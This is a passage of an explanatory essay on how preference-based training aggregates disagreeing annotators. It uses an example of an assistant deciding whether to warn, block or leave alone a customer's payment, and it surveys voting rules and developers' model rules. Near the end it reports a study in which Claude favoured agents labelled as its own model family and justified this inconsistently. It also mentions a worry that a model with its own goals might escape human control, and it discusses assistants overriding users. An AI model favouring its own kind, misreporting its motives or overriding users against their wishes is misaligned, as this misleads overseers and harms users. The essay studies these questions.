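4. The company adjusts the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

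The third step normally assumes that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is an answer's score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer with a lead of one point wins about 73 per cent of the time. This is the noisily rational chooser again, except that the formula now treats a whole crowd as one such person. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 the other, it interprets the split as a single person wavering between two answers that are almost equally good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

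### An election nobody announced

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when the annotators really are different people. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model never sees, such as who the annotator is. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all the pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule, named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, that gives points by rank. With three options, each person's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none:

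- Not intervening: 55 × 2 + 45 × 0 = 110
- Warning: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145
- Blocking: 55 × 0 + 45 × 1 = 45

The reward model produces the same order without access to anyone's ranking. A randomly chosen annotator prefers warning to not intervening 45 per cent of the time and always prefers it to blocking, so on average warning wins 72.5 per cent of its comparisons. Not intervening wins 55 per cent and blocking 22.5 per cent. These percentages are the totals above divided by two. Training therefore pushes the assistant toward warning Ines, although 55 of the 100 people would rather it didn't intervene.

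A step that looks technical can reverse this. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before they train the reward model. Not intervening would then get the highest score, because it beats each of the other options by 55 to 45.

The result also depends on which options people compare. If blocking hadn't been on the list, not intervening would have beaten warning by 55 to 45, without anyone changing their mind about either. For a language model, the options are whatever answers it happened to write, and many of them may be near-copies. Suppose it writes a second, slightly clumsier version of not intervening, which everyone ranks just below the first. If each person's ranking now gives the four options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the better version of not intervening gets 210 points and warning gets 190. Halpern and colleagues describe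 a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

### Why neither result is plainly right

Majority preference favors not intervening, but 45 people think that is the worst thing the assistant could do, whereas nobody ranks warning last. Knowing how much each person cares would help in choosing between the two. Perhaps the 55 find warnings mildly annoying and several of the 45 have seen a parent lose everything to a fraud.

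Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches it to mention the grants less often, which spares the majority a little boredom but may keep a poorer student from going to college. Averaging how much each student gains would favour mentioning the grants, but a comparison records only which answer someone prefers, not how strongly. But giving more weight to people with extreme preferences can be dangerous, because a man's rage at any warning shouldn't let him outvote ten calmer people.

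Gölz and colleagues calculated how much this missing information can cost. They define a method's *distortion* as the average benefit people could have had, divided by the average benefit they get, in the worst case. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

in some population, where k measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. At k = 5, someone choosing between the best possible answer and the worst gets it right about 99 per cent of the time, and the formula gives about 2.5. Even the best method might then give people only 40 per cent of the benefit they could have had. The usual training method can do considerably worse. These are worst cases, however, and don't show how much real users lose.

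If a company collects only one comparison from each person, it can't tell whether people are indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person would be enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. The company could then choose to aim for a result that treats the worst-off better.

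But the money belongs to Ines, and even complete knowledge of what the 100 people want would leave that out. If Groll is right that competent adults have authority over what others do for their good, nobody should block her payment for her own sake, even if all 100 people vote to block it. If the money belonged to her disabled brother and she only looked after it, a majority vote against intervening wouldn't entitle her to send it. The voters may also differ from the wider public. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the comparisons come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result doesn't reflect society's preferences at all.

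Pooling comparisons can blur two standards together, as well as two groups of people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a real dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both.

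They reduced this to 13.4 per cent by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer and then judging the answer by the bottom of its range. The new model was only slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. This method is sensible when the disputed answers explain how to hurt people. As a general rule, though, it gives the most influence to whoever objects most strongly, and in Ines's case people strongly object both to blocking and to not intervening.

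### What people would want if they knew more

Some of the 55 might change their minds if they learned that the man's photograph belonged to someone else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes converge. He thought that preventing the AI from doing something should take less agreement than making it act, so it would mostly leave things as they are where people would still disagree.

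The proposal is most attractive when people disagree about facts. But if Ines would cancel the payment on learning about the photograph, the assistant can show it to her instead of overriding her. Extrapolation matters more when she can't or won't take in the facts, but it is also much harder to trust in those cases. Ines might say she would rather be cheated once than become a suspicious person, and it isn't obvious that thinking faster would change her mind or bring her closer to the 45.

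Nobody knows how to carry out the calculation. Even if somebody did, the main objection would remain, which is the one Berlin made to officials who speak for a person's real self. If the AI says that an improved Ines wants the payment stopped, the actual Ines can't dispute this, because her protest comes from the unimproved Ines. The designers also have to decide what counts as an improvement, and an abbot and an economist would choose quite different improvements for her.

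### Principles that are fair to everyone

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks that designers should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite widely different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He also denies that a machine can get its values just by studying what people do, because somebody has to decide whose behaviour to include, for example whether to leave out sociopaths, and the people included might be mistaken too.

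John Rawls proposed that people choose fair principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they will turn out to be. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be Ines in love with an honest man, Ines being swindled, or the daughter who will have to support her once Ines's savings are gone. A warning takes a minute of the honest couple's time and might save the victim €5,000, so people behind the veil would probably accept it. In experiments that Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues published in 2023, people who didn't know what position they would have in a group were more likely to want an AI assistant to help whoever was worst off.

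Blocking is much harder to settle this way. People behind the veil still have to decide how bad it is for a machine to stop an honest couple compared with a victim's loss, which is largely what the 100 people disagreed about. They might all agree on a principle such as "respect adults' choices but prevent serious harm", but only because it doesn't tell the assistant what to do about Ines. Public justification has a similar problem, since the rules everyone could accept may be too vague to apply.

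### Choosing a voting rule openly

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should use *social choice theory*, the study of how groups can turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Since training already contains a voting rule, developers might as well choose one deliberately, and also decide who votes and on what. The 100 people's rankings give different results under different rules:

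| Rule | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Most first places | Doesn't intervene |
| Most wins in head-to-head votes | Doesn't intervene |
| Points by rank (Borda) | Warns |
| Fewest last places | Warns |
| Follow one voter, drawn by lot | 55 per cent chance of not intervening, 45 per cent of warning |

None of these rules is absurd, so whoever picks the rule has much control over the outcome. A company that put the rule to a vote would need a rule for that vote too. Choosing the rule openly is still an improvement, because people can at least see the choice and object.

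People may also lie about their preferences. Suppose that under the points rule, the 55 pretend to prefer blocking to warning. Warning drops to 90 points, blocking rises to 100, and not intervening wins with 110. If the other 45 see this coming, they can pretend that blocking is their first choice, because they prefer it to no intervention. Blocking then wins with 145 points. So if both sides lie, the assistant may override Ines even though 55 people consider that the worst option and the other 45 would have preferred a warning.

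*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Its main example is drawing one voter by lot and following her preferences. But then one customer gets a warning while another who asks for the same thing doesn't. Diekema would let the state override parents only if it would do so in all similar cases, and a lottery can't satisfy that condition.

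Nash learning from human feedback also uses chance, but only when no single answer wins every head-to-head vote. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. Gölz and colleagues proved that its worst-case distortion is as low as any method can achieve when each person supplies one comparison. With the 100 people, it would select the option of never intervening, because that option wins every head-to-head vote.

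It would randomise if majority preferences formed a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the options as the 55 do, a third rank them as the 45 do, and a third rank blocking first, not intervening second and warning last because they think warnings only upset people. Not intervening then beats warning, warning beats blocking, and blocking beats not intervening, each by two to one. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. This result concerns preferences in general, and opinions about Ines may well be less prone to cycles.

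Even with a good voting rule, training might produce the wrong ranking. A reward model scores answers by features they have in common, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, because of this, a reward model can score one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. Even if all 100 people prefer warning Ines to blocking her payment, a model trained on their choices could score blocking higher.

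### Keeping several views

Perhaps one model doesn't need to have one standard. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds of model that represent several views, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same three to sort later research:

- An *Overton* model presents the range of views that people hold. It would tell Ines why some people would send the money and others wouldn't.
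- A *steerable* model follows whichever view someone specifies. Ines could tell it in advance never to comment on her spending.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. It would warn 45 customers in every 100.

Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that state both which of these they aim for and whose opinions they use to measure success. Only four concern Overton models, and none of those tests whether a model covers the views within a particular country or subgroup.

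A distributional model can match a population's overall preferences and still be wrong about every group in it. Suppose 80 per cent of older people and 20 per cent of younger people want a warning, and the two groups are the same size. A model that warns 20 per cent of older people and 80 per cent of younger people matches the overall rate of 50 per cent, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

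One remedy is to treat groups differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that does this even when someone belongs to several groups. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the group that each method served worst, the best fixed choice would have been 1.28 times as good as the result of Nash learning, but only 1.08 times as good as the result of the new method.

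Coffee is an easy case because people don't much mind what others drink. A group label is a poor guide to whether someone wants to be overridden. Older Korean Americans, for example, split almost evenly on whether a patient should be told her diagnosis. So Ines would do better to choose her own settings, as a steerable model would let her do. Feinberg and Groll would want roughly the same for a decision that affects only her.

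Letting users choose which view an assistant follows would be a bad way to protect other people. A father who beats his son may ask an assistant to help him explain the bruises to a teacher, and his preference for the view that families should sort out their own affairs shouldn't decide whether it helps. An Overton model would be no better, since it could present every view of the father's request but would still have to help him or refuse. Somebody has to decide which settings users can't change.

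### What developers tell their models

At present the companies decide. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a long document that describes how they should think and behave. Askell and Carlsmith say in *Claude's constitution* that Askell wrote most of the text and that several Claude models contributed. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to treat users as intelligent adults able to decide what is good for them. If a choice is legal and endangers only the person making it, Claude may voice concern but should generally respect the decision. It should also care about users' long-term wellbeing, and not just give them whatever they want at the moment.

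Anthropic is more cautious about having Claude protect third parties. It wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself, but to be much less ready to step in to prevent harm that nobody has asked it to deal with. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should normally say so or decline to take part. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to practically rule out reporting people's misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could be serious. Claude could therefore refuse to help the father with his story, but it shouldn't ring the police on its own initiative.

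OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, have a different structure but recommend much the same conduct in these cases. The 2025 version's chain of command puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section on balancing users' autonomy against the risk of facilitating harm or abuse. If someone appears to be in imminent danger, the model should give safety advice and encourage the user to get help, but shouldn't contact the authorities unless instructed to. OpenAI also tells its models not to take actions aimed directly at benefiting humanity unless asked, which comes close to a ban on imposed benevolence.

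Under either set of rules, the assistant could warn Ines, and it could probably decline to send the money itself. Getting the bank to refuse the payment against her wishes would be much harder to justify, unless the bank had built the assistant and told it to stop suspected frauds. In that case, the bank would be overriding Ines through the assistant.

The two companies differ more about what should motivate a model. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, within limits. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter reported that many acquaintances think OpenAI's approach is safer, because a model with long-term goals of its own might decide it must escape human control for the greater good. A model that only follows the day's instructions has no such goals. The obvious reply is that a model with no values of its own will help anyone entitled to instruct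 it, including a bad employer.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets the public write its rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world to judge possible answers and compared their views with the Model Spec. It made some changes where the two differed, but it chose which disagreements to act on. The models also may not follow the rules. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's answers might not always live up to the document.

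### Models that intervene for one another

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed how AI models behave when another agent seems to need help. All three worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and four models from other companies (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) in seven settings. In one, a model could give up its place in a computing queue so that another agent could finish its work. They use *welfare regard* to mean considering, for others' own sake, how one's actions may benefit or harm them, which is close to benevolence. Claude's behaviour fitted this definition 38 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 32 per cent for the other models.

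In a further test, Claude monitored conversations in which one agent used harsh language toward another, and it could intervene or let the conversation continue. The researchers told Claude how many other conversations, from none to 200, would go unreviewed if it intervened. Claude always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose. This pattern comes from only three of the six conversations they tried, because the number made no clear difference in the others.

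Cassel and colleagues consider this a reasonable response, since an agent in one of the unreviewed conversations might need help more. A human monitor who cared about everyone in the queue might do the same, but so would one who cared about nobody and wanted to get through as many conversations as possible. The loss also fell on other agents rather than on Claude. Someone who suspects that a slaveholder's professed care is false can check whether it survives when it costs him money, but this test included no equivalent check.

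Claude and Gemini also favoured agents from their own model families, while Grok treated other Groks worse. In one setting, Claude could share resources with another agent, and the researchers changed only the name it saw for that agent. Claude shared 51 per cent of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude, but 15 per cent of the time with a Claude model labelled as GPT. It usually said that sharing was efficient when the label was Claude, and that it had to concentrate on its own task when the label was another model's. Claude's bias appeared in five of the seven settings, although in one of these, the monitoring setting, it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

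These explanations are a good reason not to take a model's word about its motives. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't identify those motives in any other way either. A model that comforts a struggling agent might care about it, or might be copying human manners, avoiding anything that resembles distress, or extending to other agents the helpfulness it learned to show users. It might also suspect that it is being tested. No one knows whether these agents have any welfare to protect, so an intervention that looks kind may benefit no one.

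Training on human comparisons makes it harder to tell whether a language model has anything resembling care. If annotators prefer answers that sound caring, the reward model will give those answers high scores either way.
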